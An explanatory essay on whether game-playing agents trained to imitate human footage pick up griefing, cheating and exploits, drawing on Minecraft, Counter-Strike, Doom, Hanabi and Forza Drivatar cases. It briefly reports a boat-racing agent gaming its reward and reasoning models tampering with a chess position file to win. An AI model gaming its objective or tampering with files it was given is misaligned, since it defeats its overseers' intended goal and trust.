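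Selecting gameplay by skill can favour cheaters. For *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021), Pearce and Zhu collected 95 hours of play in the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive from the developer's official servers. Their program joined matches as a spectator, followed whoever was performing best, and recorded the screen together with data on the player's position and movements. They later removed periods in which the player stood still. Because the program followed the best performers, the recorded players made 26,516 kills and died 16,324 times, whereas kills and deaths roughly balance over a whole server.

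They had good reason to prefer strong players. Earlier work that they cite had found that the skill of the demonstrators mattered as much as the amount of data, and that adding weaker players could make an agent worse. But a player with an aimbot also tends to top the scoreboard. Suppose 1% of players cheat and a cheater always comes first. A server with 20 players has at least one cheater with probability

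1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18, or 18%.

The program would then record a cheater 18% of the time, although only one player in a hundred cheats. Real cheaters do not always lead, so 18% is the most it could be in this example. Pearce and Zhu also suspect that the game groups players partly by how trustworthy their accounts are, which may have kept many cheaters off the servers they visited. They mention a "widespread cheating problem" in the game, but only to explain why its developer restricts automated control. They do not describe removing cheaters from the footage.

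Pearce and Zhu's inverse dynamics model was a set of hand-written rules that worked out mouse movements from changes in where the player was looking. It would not have distinguished an aimbot's turns from the player's own. But the agent could only choose from a coarse grid of mouse movements, which would limit how precisely it could copy an aimbot's aim. After training the agent on the server recordings, Pearce and Zhu trained it further on about three hours of play by one strong player, whose actions they recorded directly. This further training probably weakened whatever the agent had learned from cheaters.

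NitroGen filters its footage by player activity. When Magne and colleagues trained on all of the footage, the policy too often did nothing, so they kept only stretches in which the player was pressing a button or moving a joystick at least half of the time. This left 55% of the data. The filter probably removes much of the sabotage in which players stand idle while their team loses, but it keeps active griefing, which may then make up a larger share of the remaining data.

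An aimbot should also affect labels taken from a controller display differently from labels inferred from the picture. The display shows the player's own inputs, so if cheating software moves the view, the frames show a sudden turn but the labels contain no matching joystick movement. The policy would then have trouble learning the aimbot's aim, though nobody designed the method for that purpose.

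For Pixels to Play, Yue and colleagues filtered public videos with a commercial vision-language model. They first used it to check each video's title, description, topic and thumbnail for relevance to their search. They then ran it over the whole video to mark scenes without gameplay, such as introductions, for removal. The same kind of model could also flag players who seem to be wrecking someone else's work, but the team describes no such step. Of the filters considered here, this one seems the least likely to increase or reduce misconduct.

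| Footage | Source and size | What the filter keeps | Conduct as a criterion | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, Baker and colleagues | Web video; about 270,000 hours reduced to 70,000 | Survival mode with a clean picture, preferably single-player | None described | Less griefing of people, but also fewer examples of respect for property |
| Counter-Strike, Pearce and Zhu | Official game servers; 95 hours | The best current player, while moving | None described | Possibly more cheating |
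| NitroGen, Magne and colleagues | Web video with a controller display; 71,000 hours reduced to 40,000 | Stretches with frequent button or joystick input | None described | Less idling; active griefing stays |
| Pixels to Play, Yue and colleagues | Public video and paid players; hours not reported | Relevant videos, without scenes that are not gameplay | None described | Probably little |

Developers who commission their own recordings have an easier option, because they know who is playing and can tell them beforehand what not to do. The high price of such footage limits how much they can collect. Google DeepMind took this approach with SIMA, which Magne and colleagues describe as one of the agents that could cover only a few games because their makers relied on expensive, specially collected demonstrations. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents its successor.

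Developers who can tell players how to play do not always use that control to improve conduct. OpenAI first told its Minecraft contractors to play "like you normally would". Later it gave some of them narrower tasks, such as building a basic house within ten minutes in a newly generated world. Such a world contains little to grief, so the task would have reduced misconduct, although its purpose was to teach building. By contrast, the racing series Forza, whose computer opponents copy players, has a rule against recording griefers.

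A gameplay dataset can also be made without human players. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding program writes both a small game and a scripted player to demonstrate it. One scene is used for two tasks, shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. The dataset includes a recording only if the scripted player completed the task and the run passed an automatic check. The footage therefore contains no griefing by human players. It could still contain exploits if the check only tests whether the red targets fell, because a run that reached the goal through a bug would pass.

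### What developers say about harmful footage

Baker and colleagues make the most direct statement, noting that players could use Minecraft's blocks to spell out offensive messages. They saw no attempts at this in the contractor videos they watched. They add that the agent could learn such behavior if it occurs in the internet videos, but they expect it to be so rare that the agent is unlikely to reproduce it.

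This expectation is reasonable for messages built from blocks, which are presumably rare and which a clumsy agent would seldom finish. The argument is weaker for simpler acts such as killing a villager or breaking a wall, which may also be far more common in the footage.

A small share of a huge dataset can also be a lot of material. If griefing filled 0.5% of the 70,000 hours, the agent would have trained on 350 hours of it. OpenAI's recordings of contractors building houses came to about 420 hours, and after further training on them, the agent made 213 times as many crafting tables. The comparison is loose, because those hours were concentrated in a separate stage of training, while griefing would be scattered through the whole dataset. Still, Baker and colleagues suggest that an agent can have skills it does not show. Theirs never smelted iron from start to finish, but they thought it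 might have a latent ability to do so because it had trained on videos of players using furnaces. An agent that had trained on videos of griefing could likewise have a latent ability to grief.

Baker and colleagues give no measurement to support their expectation about the web footage. They checked still images before sending them to labellers and found nothing offensive. A still can show a slur written in blocks, but it would rarely be enough to identify griefing.

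Reviewers could do a basic audit by watching 600 randomly chosen one-minute clips. The ten hours of viewing would cost $72 at the $7.20 an hour that the image workers earned. If the reviewers found no misconduct, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of such clips contain misconduct recognisable to a viewer. They would disagree about intent, as the Tribunal's volunteers did, and would need more context for some clips, but the result would still be better than a guess.

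The other teams say less about harmful behavior. Magne and colleagues discuss bias in NitroGen's data, but they mean that it has too many action games and games played with a controller. Yue and colleagues don't mention harmful behavior, although they are considering also training on recordings of their own product's users, with consent.

Pearce and Zhu's ethics statement is about military themes and privacy. To get precise movement data, they read the game's memory, a technique usually associated with hacking. To keep their agent from cheating, they extracted information only about the player they were watching and gave the agent nothing that a human player would lack. They also removed players' names from the data for privacy, which makes it harder for anyone else to find out whether the game's developer later banned some of them for cheating.

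## Experiments with agents trained on human play

No published study appears to have measured griefing or cheating in an agent pretrained on online video. OpenAI has released its pretrained Minecraft models, though, so a researcher could put one in a village and count its attacks on villagers.

Other work on misbehaving agents in games has not focused on copying human play. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026), language models play as a team, and one of them acts as a troll because its prompt tells it to take over its teammates' jobs and excuse this as helping. Since the misconduct comes from the prompt, the experiment cannot show how copying players affects behavior. *Fig* (2026), which offers definitions for rating agents' behavior in games, defines exploitation as taking advantage of a loophole or oversight, and sabotage as deliberately reducing another agent's ability to reach its objective.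 Raters could apply the definition of exploitation to a cloned agent unchanged. For sabotage, they would struggle to judge whether the agent acted deliberately, since a cloned policy may wreck a house only because players did so at similar moments.

The nearest evidence concerns damage to computer-run villages, styles of fighting and the habits of card players.

### Harm to Minecraft villages

In 2022 the MineRL BASALT competition invited teams to build Minecraft agents for four tasks that are hard to score automatically. The tasks, described in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), were to find a cave, make and photograph a waterfall, build an animal pen in a village, and add a house to a village in the local style. The organisers supplied a baseline agent, which was OpenAI's pretrained policy trained further on recordings of people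 doing the tasks.

The leading entries also used the pretrained model. The winning team, GoUp, used a further-trained version to move the agent around the world, and object detectors and hand-written rules for the rest. UniTeam, which came second, used the model to find the recorded moment most similar to the current one and then copied what the player had done next. Several of the agents therefore relied partly on web video, although UniTeam's agent took its actions from the task recordings.

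*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) contains recordings from the competition and the judges' verdicts on 3,049 paired comparisons of 17 agents: the 13 top entries, the baseline, an agent that acted at random, and two of the paper's authors playing as human experts. In each comparison, a paid online worker who had passed a Minecraft quiz watched two videos that began in the same place, then said which player was better and which seemed more human-like.

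In the two village tasks, which make up 1,645 of the comparisons, the workers also said whether each player had harmed the village. The examples of harm they received were attacking villagers, damaging houses or farms, and taking animals from existing pens. These acts look like griefing, although the victims are controlled by the computer.

The paper shows the scores for individual questions only in a bar chart. According to its text, no machine-learning algorithm did better than the human experts on any question, which would include harm, and the random agent should do badly on everything except causing the least harm. Random key presses presumably rarely take an agent to a villager or keep the attack button down long enough to break a wall. An agent can therefore do well on the harm question because it can do little at all. The baseline was also weak, scoring −0.32 on a scale where the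 human experts scored 2.17 and 2.43 and the random agent scored −1.35.

The chart also rests on little data, with only 394 comparisons of six agents spread over all four tasks. If these comparisons are divided among the tasks as in the full set, each agent appears in about 40 for the pen and 30 for the house. With samples this small, an agent that harms the village in 5% of its videos could easily look no better than one that does so in 15%. The judgements are not independent either. The benchmark lists only eleven test worlds per task, so different workers probably watched many of the same videos.

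The full release would allow a better estimate. It contains about 3,300 answers on harm (nearly 200 per agent) and a written reason for every overall verdict. Some of the workers' reasons may describe attacks.

Even a precise rate of harm would be hard to interpret, because the people who recorded the demonstrations were told not to harm the village and were given the same list of examples as the judges. If an agent trained further on their recordings breaks down a villager's wall, it may have kept that behavior from the web footage, or it may have hit the wall by mistake while clearing ground.

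The recordings may also be a source of this behaviour. The instructions allowed players to reshape the ground around a house and to kill surplus animals that had wandered into the new pen. A policy that learned to kill animals, but not when this was allowed, could kill them elsewhere in the village. The organisers also did not check every recording. They counted an episode as successful if the player ended it by hand instead of dying or running out of time, even if the village was damaged.

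Clumsiness is a plausible explanation when an agent hits a villager. Kanervisto and colleagues note that people take a fraction of a second to react to a surprise, so a recording pairs the reaction with a later frame than the one that caused it. An agent trained on such recordings may learn to swing its sword just after a zombie has moved, when a villager may be standing in its place. Their own agents, which had a small network and no memory, played very badly. They reached less than 5% of the human score in Ms. Pac-Man and did worse than random play in Video Pinball.

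To separate these explanations, a team could train two policies on the same village recordings, one starting from OpenAI's pretrained model and the other from random weights. If the pretrained policy did more harm, the web footage might be the cause. But that policy would also be more skilled, and skill makes harm easier, so the team would have to compare the two in situations both can handle, such as standing beside a villager with a tool in hand. The team could also look at how each agent does harm. A single blow can be an accident, but an agent that chases a fleeing villager and hits it until it dies has probably learned to do so.

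### Aggressive and cautious players

The clearest evidence that clones take on a player's style comes from the shooter Doom 2. For *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom* (2024), Spick, Bradley and colleagues at Sony recorded ten people across 41 deathmatches, in which players fight each other on a single map. They then trained separate clones on the three players who won most often. After watching the clones, they described one as aggressive, one as safe and one as a mixture. The player names below are pseudonyms, and the figures are averages per match.

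| Player | Style of the clone | Kills: player | Kills: clone | Deaths: player | Deaths: clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointlessSolitaire | Aggressive | 20.1 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| NebulousFellow | Mixed | 15.8 | 9.3 | 12.9 | 10.2 |
| LeanCeiling | Safe | 15.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

The players fought other people and the clones fought the game's built-in bots, so the two groups can be compared only by the differences within each. PointlessSolitaire died 41% more often than LeanCeiling, and its clone died 43% more often than LeanCeiling's. The difference in kills was 32% between the players but 18% between their clones. Maps of the clones' movements fit these numbers. PointlessSolitaire and its clone tended to rush to the dangerous centre of the arena, while LeanCeiling and its clone kept more to the edges. However, NebulousFellow died most often among the players but not among the clones.

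The differences between the three clones are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them. The team tested saved versions of each clone in short matches and kept the one that did the most damage, which favours aggression even in the clone of a cautious player and may have blurred the differences in style. They also trained the policy on equal numbers of examples with a key pressed and not pressed, so the examples no longer reflected how often players fired. The study therefore supports the claim that clones copy style, but it cannot test whether they match the players' rates of actions such as firing.

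Shooting is the purpose of a deathmatch, so none of this is misconduct. It is relevant to griefing because aggressive players and griefers both differ from other players in where they go and whom they approach. The Doom clones reproduced such tendencies with a memory of only fifteen input frames, or about 0.7 seconds. This was enough for them to run towards a crowd, but not to remember an earlier attack and retaliate for it.

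In the same paper, Spick and colleagues also trained agents by reinforcement learning, without any human examples. Like the strongest humans, these agents headed for the centre, circled its pillars for cover and ran through lava to pick up armour. However, they swung the view in fast jerks when aiming, whereas people and clones mostly used small, slow movements. The distance from the human distribution of turning speed was 0.021 for the clones and 0.141 for the reinforcement-learning agents. Human-like mouse movement is therefore better evidence of copying than a rush to the centre, which is weak evidence because an agent can discover on its own that it works.

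Clones can also miss habits that are obvious in the recordings. In *Humanlike Behavior in a Third-Person Shooter with Imitation Learning*, Farhang, Mulcahy and colleagues trained a model on one-on-one fights in Fortnite and told it which of four players to imitate. Some players crouched or jumped often, and others never did. The model reproduced these differences, but it crouched and jumped less than the players did, and it did not copy one player's crouching at all.

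The training method may explain part of this. It minimised the squared error of each predicted action, and the agent pressed a key only if the prediction passed a threshold. If players crouch in 20% of similar moments, the best prediction is 0.2, so with a threshold of one half the agent never crouches there. The agent would therefore omit rare misconduct and exaggerate common misconduct, much like an agent that always picks the most likely action.

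The problem with firing was more worrying. Players usually held the trigger down once they had found the target, so the recordings contained few examples of starting to fire. The model learned to fire mainly when it had already fired within the previous 60 frames, or about two seconds. To get it started, Farhang and colleagues added a hand-written rule that fired whenever the aim was roughly right. An accidental shot could presumably have had the same effect. The theory predicts this feedback for a clumsy agent beside a villager, although here the model only had to learn that firing continues, not that some players are more violent than others.

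### Rare habits in a card game

Most misconduct is rarer than firing a gun in a shooter, so it matters how well clones reproduce uncommon habits. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and ranks, and try to play cards in the right order.

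Experienced players agree on conventions that make a hint mean more than it literally does. In one of them, the finesse, a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different card that nobody has hinted at. From the literal information alone, such plays looked reckless. Among 193 plays of an unhinted card right after a colour hint about another card, the calculated chance of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. Fukushima and Puphal call the difference between these figures the convention gap:

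convention gap = average calculated chance of failure − actual failure rate.

A gap near zero means that plays did about as well as the literal hints predict. A negative gap means that they did worse.

In one experiment, researchers cloned human players by training a network to imitate their play in 1,700 recorded games. As a control, they trained an identical network on the same amount of play by an artificial agent. They registered their predictions before training. Neither clone could cooperate with a copy of itself, and the human clone scored zero in every such game, so they tested each clone with the original artificial agent as its partner.

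The human clone had learned the most common convention, which is to play a card immediately after a colour hint about it. For the newest card in the hand, its gap was 59.9 percentage points, slightly above the artificial agent's 56.8. It failed in the rare situations, as the table shows. Some plays appear in more than one row.

| Situation | Share of the players' plays | Players' gap | Clone's gap |
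|---|---|---|---|
| Colour hint about a different card | 1.1% | 48.9 | −5.7 |
| Rank hint about a different card | 0.8% | 39.9 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted at | 1.1% | 37.2 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted at | 0.7% | 35.3 | −17.6 |

When the clone played a newest card that nobody had hinted at, it failed 95.5% of the time, though it made few such plays. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the clone copied the play without learning when people make it. Whether the clone lost a convention depended on how often the situation occurred in training, not on how useful the convention was.

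Their choice of partner allows another explanation. The artificial agent hardly ever plays in the situations where people use the finesse, so its hints probably do not carry that meaning. Even a clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would fail with this partner, because it would read such a hint as an instruction to play an unhinted card. Fukushima and Puphal note that the control clone did not fail in this way with the same partner, but that clone had learned from the artificial agent, so it had not learned the finesse and could not misapply it. A test with human partners who use the convention would show which explanation is right.

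Both explanations raise a similar concern about misconduct. If the clone did not retain information about when a rare act is appropriate, an agent trained on Minecraft footage might copy the killing of villagers without learning when players consider it acceptable. If the clone retained the convention but misapplied it, the agent might treat a stranger on a peaceful server as though the two had agreed to a duel. Restraint often depends on the situation. Attacking everyone except allies is a more complicated rule than attacking everyone, and a clone trained on little data may learn only the simpler rule.

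The Hanabi result does not show that rare misconduct disappears, because the convention gap measures whether plays succeed, not how often a clone attempts them. A finesse is worthless without good timing, but an unnecessary attack on a villager does not need it. The result is therefore most relevant to exploits that work only at a precise moment and to sabotage that has to pass for bad luck.

The amount of data matters too. The training games contained roughly 40,000 plays, so a situation that made up 1% of them supplied about 400 examples. In a separate series, clones of the artificial agent became more faithful with more data. The correlation between their gaps and the original's rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000. A habit as rare in OpenAI's Minecraft footage as the finesse is in Hanabi can still supply far more examples.

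### AlphaStar's redundant clicks

Reinforcement learning often follows cloning, and a habit that doesn't reduce the agent's reward could survive this further training. A popular example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II in matches DeepMind made public in 2019. Human players often click the same destination several times when one click would do, and spectators noticed that AlphaStar did too.

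DeepMind reported that AlphaStar first learned by imitating recordings of human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. Kanervisto and colleagues note that imitation alone produced proficient play. DeepMind also reported that AlphaStar performed fewer actions per minute on average than its professional opponents, and attributed this partly to the agent's initial training on human recordings.

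Outside commentators guessed that the agent had picked up its redundant clicks from the recordings and never unlearned them. This is plausible because an extra click to the same place doesn't raise the score, so an agent would have little reason to invent it. But the extra click barely lowers the score either, and an agent that must keep issuing commands might repeat itself without any human example. Testing the guess would require comparing the agent with one trained from scratch. If the guess is right, agents might also retain misconduct from the recordings that doesn't affect the score, such as hitting a villager in passing.

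### Exploits without human examples

Agents can also discover by trial and error that misconduct raises their score. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained with reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored higher than human players. The agent had no griefer to copy, although a spectator who didn't know how it was trained might have thought it was imitating one.

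In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. It asked several of them to beat a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some tampered with the file that stored the position, although nobody had told them to cheat. This is a weaker control than the boat race because the models were trained on a great deal of human text, including accounts of hacking. Still, they did not learn the trick from recordings of chess games, which contain only moves.

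An agent trained on footage and then rewarded for winning could learn an exploit from either the footage or the reward, so removing every exploit from the footage would not guarantee that it plays fair. To find out whether the footage contributed, a developer could apply the same reinforcement learning to the cloned policy and to an untrained agent, then compare whether and how soon each finds the exploit. Sabotage of one's own team is easier to trace. It lowers the team's score, so an agent rewarded for winning has no reason to learn it. If a competent agent does it anyway, the recordings are the more likely source.

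## Released games whose computer opponents copied players

Millions of people were racing against copies of other players years before anyone trained agents to imitate gameplay in internet videos. The best-documented copies are Drivatars, the computer-driven opponents in Microsoft's Forza racing games. For much of the series' history, each Drivatar imitated a particular person's driving. It learned from data the game logged while that person drove, so nobody had to infer the controls from video. Drivatars can therefore help show whether agents that copy players pick up their bad driving, but not whether agents still pick up misconduct when the button presses must be inferred from video.

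### How a Drivatar copied its player

Drivatars first appeared in 2005, in the original Forza Motorsport. According to AI and Games' *How Forza's Drivatar Actually Works* (2021), the game already had a controller that could steer a car along the racing line, the most efficient path around the track. The Drivatar adjusted this controller to drive more like a given person. For each part of the racing line, a neural network proposed one or more combinations of steering and throttle. Each proposal had a confidence based on how often the player had done something similar, and the car used the proposal with the highest confidence.

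Like any agent that always takes its most likely action, a Drivatar would presumably never ram anyone if its player did so only occasionally, but it might ram someone at every bend if its player did so at most bends.

The early Drivatars learned on the player's own console and mostly stayed there. Dan Greenawalt, creative director at Forza Motorsport's developer, Turn 10, compared the first version to a Tamagotchi, a virtual pet, in Engadget's *Forza Motorsport 5's 'Drivatar' system fine-tunes the competition*. Forza Motorsport 5, released in November 2013, moved the learning to Microsoft's servers. The game collected driving data from every connected player and sent the resulting Drivatars into other people's races. Two months before release, Microsoft's own publicity, Xbox Wire's *How “Forza Motorsport 5” is Defining New Generation Racing*, said that if an expert drove aggressively, the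 expert's Drivatar would race "the same exact way". Engadget's reporter needed almost an hour of a two-hour demonstration to establish a Drivatar, and could not judge how well the system would work.

In an interview relayed by Operation Sports, Greenawalt gave the more specific example of brake-checking, in which a driver brakes with another car close behind. He explained that the system did not need a definition of the move. If, hypothetically, 300,000 of a million players did it, the system would learn that people do it, on which tracks and in which cars, and whether they do it to friends. He also said that a Drivatar would not necessarily brake-check unless its owner had trained it to. Each Drivatar thus used manoeuvres learned from all players, selected according to its owner's data.

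Greenawalt presented brake-checking as part of the craft of racing, but the driver behind can see it as an attempt to cause a crash. The system would learn the move in either case, as behaviour cloning would.

Unlike the cloned Minecraft agents, each Drivatar belonged to a known player, so the system did not have to work out from the car's recent collisions what type of driver it was imitating. An accidental bump should therefore not have set off the feedback that can turn a clumsy agent into a persistent griefer.

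Microsoft advertised the differences in temperament. Xbox Wire's *Forza Horizon 2* (2014) promised that some opponents might bounce off the player's car to get round a tight turn. Forza Horizon, a sister series by the studio Playground Games, lets players leave the road. According to the article, Drivatars in the second game emphasised aggression and willingness to take shortcuts more than precise braking. They also began to find their own cross-country shortcuts, which the developers had not expected, so a surprising manoeuvre did not have to come from any one player even in a system built to copy players.

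### What the griefing filter could catch

Before Forza Motorsport 5 came out, Siliconera asked the team what would happen if players trained "Griefatars". Brian Ekberg, the game's community manager, replied that the Drivatar stopped recording when a player turned around and drove against traffic. Developers rarely describe such filters for conduct, and the makers of the research datasets do not report any.

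Driving the wrong way is about the easiest form of griefing to detect, because the game can compare the car's direction with the track's without having to judge the player's intent. Such a rule would also discard the odd moment when an honest driver has spun and is turning back, but losing those moments would do little harm.

A filter that removed only wrong-way driving would not remove ramming, sideswiping or brake-checking. Ekberg gave only that one example, and the filter may have covered more. But it cannot have been meant to remove everything that annoys other drivers, since Greenawalt described brake-checking as something the system would learn.

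Ekberg also said that an occasional bad race would not turn a Drivatar into a terrible driver. He meant skill, but the same should hold for conduct. Many clean races would outweigh one evening of ramming, but a player who rammed people every evening would have no clean races to outweigh it.

To filter out ramming in 2013, the game would have had to decide who was at fault in each collision, which Turn 10 still found difficult ten years later. The studio had by then built a system to do this so that it could penalise players during races. Its developers explain in Forza's *In the Garage* that they trained the system with machine learning on collision data, most of it from players, and that the game reports every collision to them. Players complained about inconsistent and unfair penalties for both intentional and accidental collisions. Video Games Chronicle's *Turn 10 addresses complaints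 about Forza Motorsport progression, AI and race regulations* reports that the studio acknowledged the errors and planned to correct them using data from experienced competitive players.

Mistakes about fault would also change what a Drivatar learns from the races that remain. Suppose that one collision in ten is deliberate, and that a filter catches 80% of the deliberate ones but wrongly flags 10% of the accidents. Among the collisions it keeps, the deliberate share falls from 10% to

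(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.024, or 2.4%.

That is a large improvement, but 53% of the collisions the filter discards are accidents, which tend to happen when cars race close together. The filter would therefore throw away some of the recordings from which a Drivatar could learn to drive beside another car.

### The option to limit aggression

For Forza Motorsport 6, released in 2015, Turn 10 added a setting that players had asked for. Greenawalt said in Gamereactor's *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing* that with it on, Drivatars would keep their humanity but "won't drive like jerks". Forza Support's *Difficulty Assists and Drivatars* describes an option called Limit Aggression, which prevents Drivatars from blocking or sideswiping. Without it, they behave as they have learned.

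That wording implies that the developers thought some Drivatars had learned to block and sideswipe despite the filter. The setting appears to restrain the car during the race without changing what it has learned. This is easier than cleaning the data, because the game can prevent certain moves without working out why a player made them.

Drivatars could also carry habits from one game to the next. Greenawalt told Gamereactor that Forza Motorsport 6 drew on millions of data points from its predecessor and from Forza Horizon 2. A player who learned to shove and cut corners in Horizon's open countryside, where both are part of the fun, might then have had a Drivatar that did the same on a racing circuit. Turn 10 does not seem to have published any measurement of whether this happened.

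Players disagreed about whether the setting worked. In the forum thread *Limit aggression*, one player noticed no difference, and another thought it made the Drivatars somewhat less aggressive, though they still braked in front of people and rammed them from behind. A player in a second thread, *Is there any word on the Drivatar aggression setting?*, believed it made collisions more likely. The player said that cars with limited aggression kept to a single line and reacted too late to anyone in the way, while cars without the limit tried to avoid collisions unless a particular Drivatar was nasty. Someone else in that thread had left the setting on the whole time and had no trouble.

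The second player's explanation is worth taking seriously, whether or not it was right about Forza, because a car that cannot leave its line will hit any car in its way. The driver it hits will probably call it aggressive.

The same player reported that friends who dive into corners had Drivatars that did too. This is better evidence of copying than most complaints, because the player knew how the friends drove. But the friends' names were on the cars, so the player may have seen what they expected.

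### Aggression after the copying stopped

Turn 10 stopped copying players' driving when it released *Forza Motorsport* in October 2023. Chris Esaki, the game's creative director, gave the need to reduce aggressive driving as one of the reasons in *Forza Motorsport's New AI and Physics Make Every Race Competitive* (Esaki, 2023). Drivatars would still borrow the cars and customised designs of a player's friends, but not their driving. Wccftech (2023), reporting on Esaki's presentation, added that the old system had replicated "unsafe drivers" as well as safe ones.

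This is the clearest indication from Forza's developers that the copies had picked up players' bad driving, but it is weak evidence because the studio was promoting a replacement and neither account gives a collision rate for the old Drivatars. The older opponents also depended on more than players' data. Wccftech reports that the developers of Forza Motorsport 7 had added three driving lines by hand, so cars may sometimes have collided because they were competing for the same strip of road.

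Greenawalt, by then Forza's general manager, said in the magazine preview carried by Readly (2023) that the new system used machine learning to train the Drivatar to control the car and a separate optimiser to produce the lines for it to follow. Both steps took place before the game's release. According to Esaki, the computer drove each track 26,000 times to find the fastest line. Wccftech reported that the new game had nineteen lines for each combination of track, car and weather, and that in a comparison on one track its opponents were 13 seconds faster than the old ones.

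But aggression remained a problem. Around the end of 2023, Turn 10 named "overly aggressive AI" among its top priorities for early 2024, along with a cleaner start into the first corner, where many of the problems were worst. Players also complained that opponents braked abruptly, although these opponents did not copy people. Ten years earlier, Greenawalt had described similar behavior in a system that learned to brake in front of other cars because people did it.

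Turn 10 Studios later explained why Drivatars crashed into other cars in *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025). The studio had used thousands of simulated laps to produce a custom racing line for each track layout and type of car. In traffic, however, the Drivatars frequently left that line to look for another, which could cause a collision or send them off the track, and they merged awkwardly when they tried to return. The fastest line for a car on an empty track doesn't account for leaving room for others. In response, Turn 10 trained the Drivatars on several lines of traffic so that they could race well without following the single best one. Like the boat that OpenAI trained to score points, the Drivatars crashed into others without having learned to do so from griefers.

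The older Drivatars may well have rammed people because players did, and the new ones for a different reason. Comparing the two games cannot show whether copying caused the ramming, because Turn 10 changed so much else at once. The opponents became faster and used more of the track, and the simulated tyres touched the ground at eight points instead of one. The number of complaints also depends on how many people play and how much they expect from a game advertised for its clean racing.

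### The case of bowie knife99

Forza Horizon 6 came out in May 2026, and within about a week one of its Drivatars had become notorious. Players posted clips of a car named bowie knife99 ramming their cars, forcing them off the road or landing on their roofs. Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME* collected some of the complaints, and Xbox's British account on X wished a happy bank holiday to everyone except bowie knife99.

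Much of the press blamed a real player. ABP Live's *This Forza Horizon 6 AI Driver Has Already Crashed More Cars* (2026) said that a player had apparently loved crashing into others and that the player's digital twin was now doing it to everyone. It mentioned a theory that the player was an influencer with early access to the game, but said nobody had confirmed an identity. *Noční můra na trati. Forza Horizon 6 má padoucha, který terorizuje hráče*, on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, stated as fact that a Drivatar's style comes from real players' driving.

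Other outlets were less sure. Xboxdynasty's *Forza Horizon 6* (2026) found that the Xbox profile named BowieKnife99 was private, and left open whether the car reflected a real person's extreme driving or some oddity in the AI. Insider Gaming's *Who is BowieKnife99?* said the driver seemed to be invented by Playground Games, which fills the grid when the player has too few friends to supply opponents. Game Industry Library's *How Forza Rebuilt Their Drivatar AI System* claimed that Drivatars in Forza Horizon 6 use no human driving data at all, only players' names and car designs, but cited no statement from the developer. Turn 10 abandoned copying in its own game in 2023, but that does not establish what Playground Games did three years later.

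Playground Games' public updates address how the opponents behave but do not explain how they were trained. In *Thank You for Playing Forza Horizon 6!* (2026), dated 22 May, the studio promised to investigate opponents that were too fast. In June, it announced improvements to difficulty balancing in *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Release Notes* (2026). The same update fixed a problem with how Drivatars behaved at the start of a race. Gould reported this fix in *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage*, but did not yet know what effect it would have. A July update was meant to reduce excessive collisions at the entry to corners, according to the studio's *Forza Horizon 6 Italian Exotics Release Notes* (2026).

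These fixes suggest that the problem went beyond one Drivatar, and Gould mentions that the clips showed others behaving the same way. The fixes do not reveal the cause, because a developer can restrain a copied habit as easily as any other, as Turn 10 did with the aggression setting. The cause remains unknown unless the developer publishes how it trained this Drivatar. *The face of Forza has retired* (Harrison-Lord, 2026) reports that Microsoft merged its two Forza studios in September, so any explanation would now have to come from their successor.

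The Drivatar bowie knife99 may not have driven worse than the others. Windows Central put the number of players at over six million. If each had met the car in ten races, and it had hit them by accident in one race out of a thousand, there would have been 60,000 collisions, which is plenty for a week of video clips. Once the name was famous, players had a reason to save a clip when bowie knife99 hit them and to ignore the same bump from another car. Some also went looking for revenge and reported that the car fought back, so some clips may begin after the player's own attack.

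### Gran Turismo Sophy

The rival series Gran Turismo has an opponent, Gran Turismo Sophy, that learned to race without human examples. Sony's researchers started work on it in early 2020, and it is now a permanent feature of the game, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). Peter Wurman, who worked on the project, explains in the MIT Alumni Association's *Outmaneuvering Gran Turismo Drivers with AI* that it learned by reinforcement learning, with penalties for mistakes. It drove against itself, earlier versions of itself and the game's built-in opponents, according to *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*.

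The penalties covered collisions for which people would usually blame the driver, such as rear-ending or sideswiping another car, or colliding with one on a curve. The drivers became timid if the penalties were too high and dangerous if they were too low.

Suppose that ramming a rival gains two seconds and always causes a collision, while a fair attempt to pass gains one second on average and causes a collision 5% of the time. If each collision carries a penalty of λ seconds, ramming is worthwhile only when λ is below 2. A fair attempt to pass is worthwhile when 0.05λ is less than 1, so λ must be below 20. Any penalty between 2 and 20 seconds therefore produces a driver who passes but does not ram.

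In the crowd at the first corner, however, a fair attempt might cause a collision 60% of the time. Such an attempt is worthwhile only if λ is below about 1.7, and no penalty can prevent ramming without also preventing fair attempts. Penalising only collisions that are the driver's fault helps, because fewer fair attempts count against the driver, but it requires a definition of fault. The computer scientist Peter Stone, in the abstract of a talk on Sophy for UT Austin's *ML+X Seminar*, describes racing as a domain where agents must respect "imprecisely defined human norms".

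Sophy avoids the risk of copying a griefer, but its designers still had to turn an unwritten idea of fair racing into something a program could check, much as the designers of a ramming filter must. If Sophy rams somebody, the likely causes are a penalty that is too small or misses that type of collision, or an opponent who drives unlike those it trained against.

### Telling the causes apart

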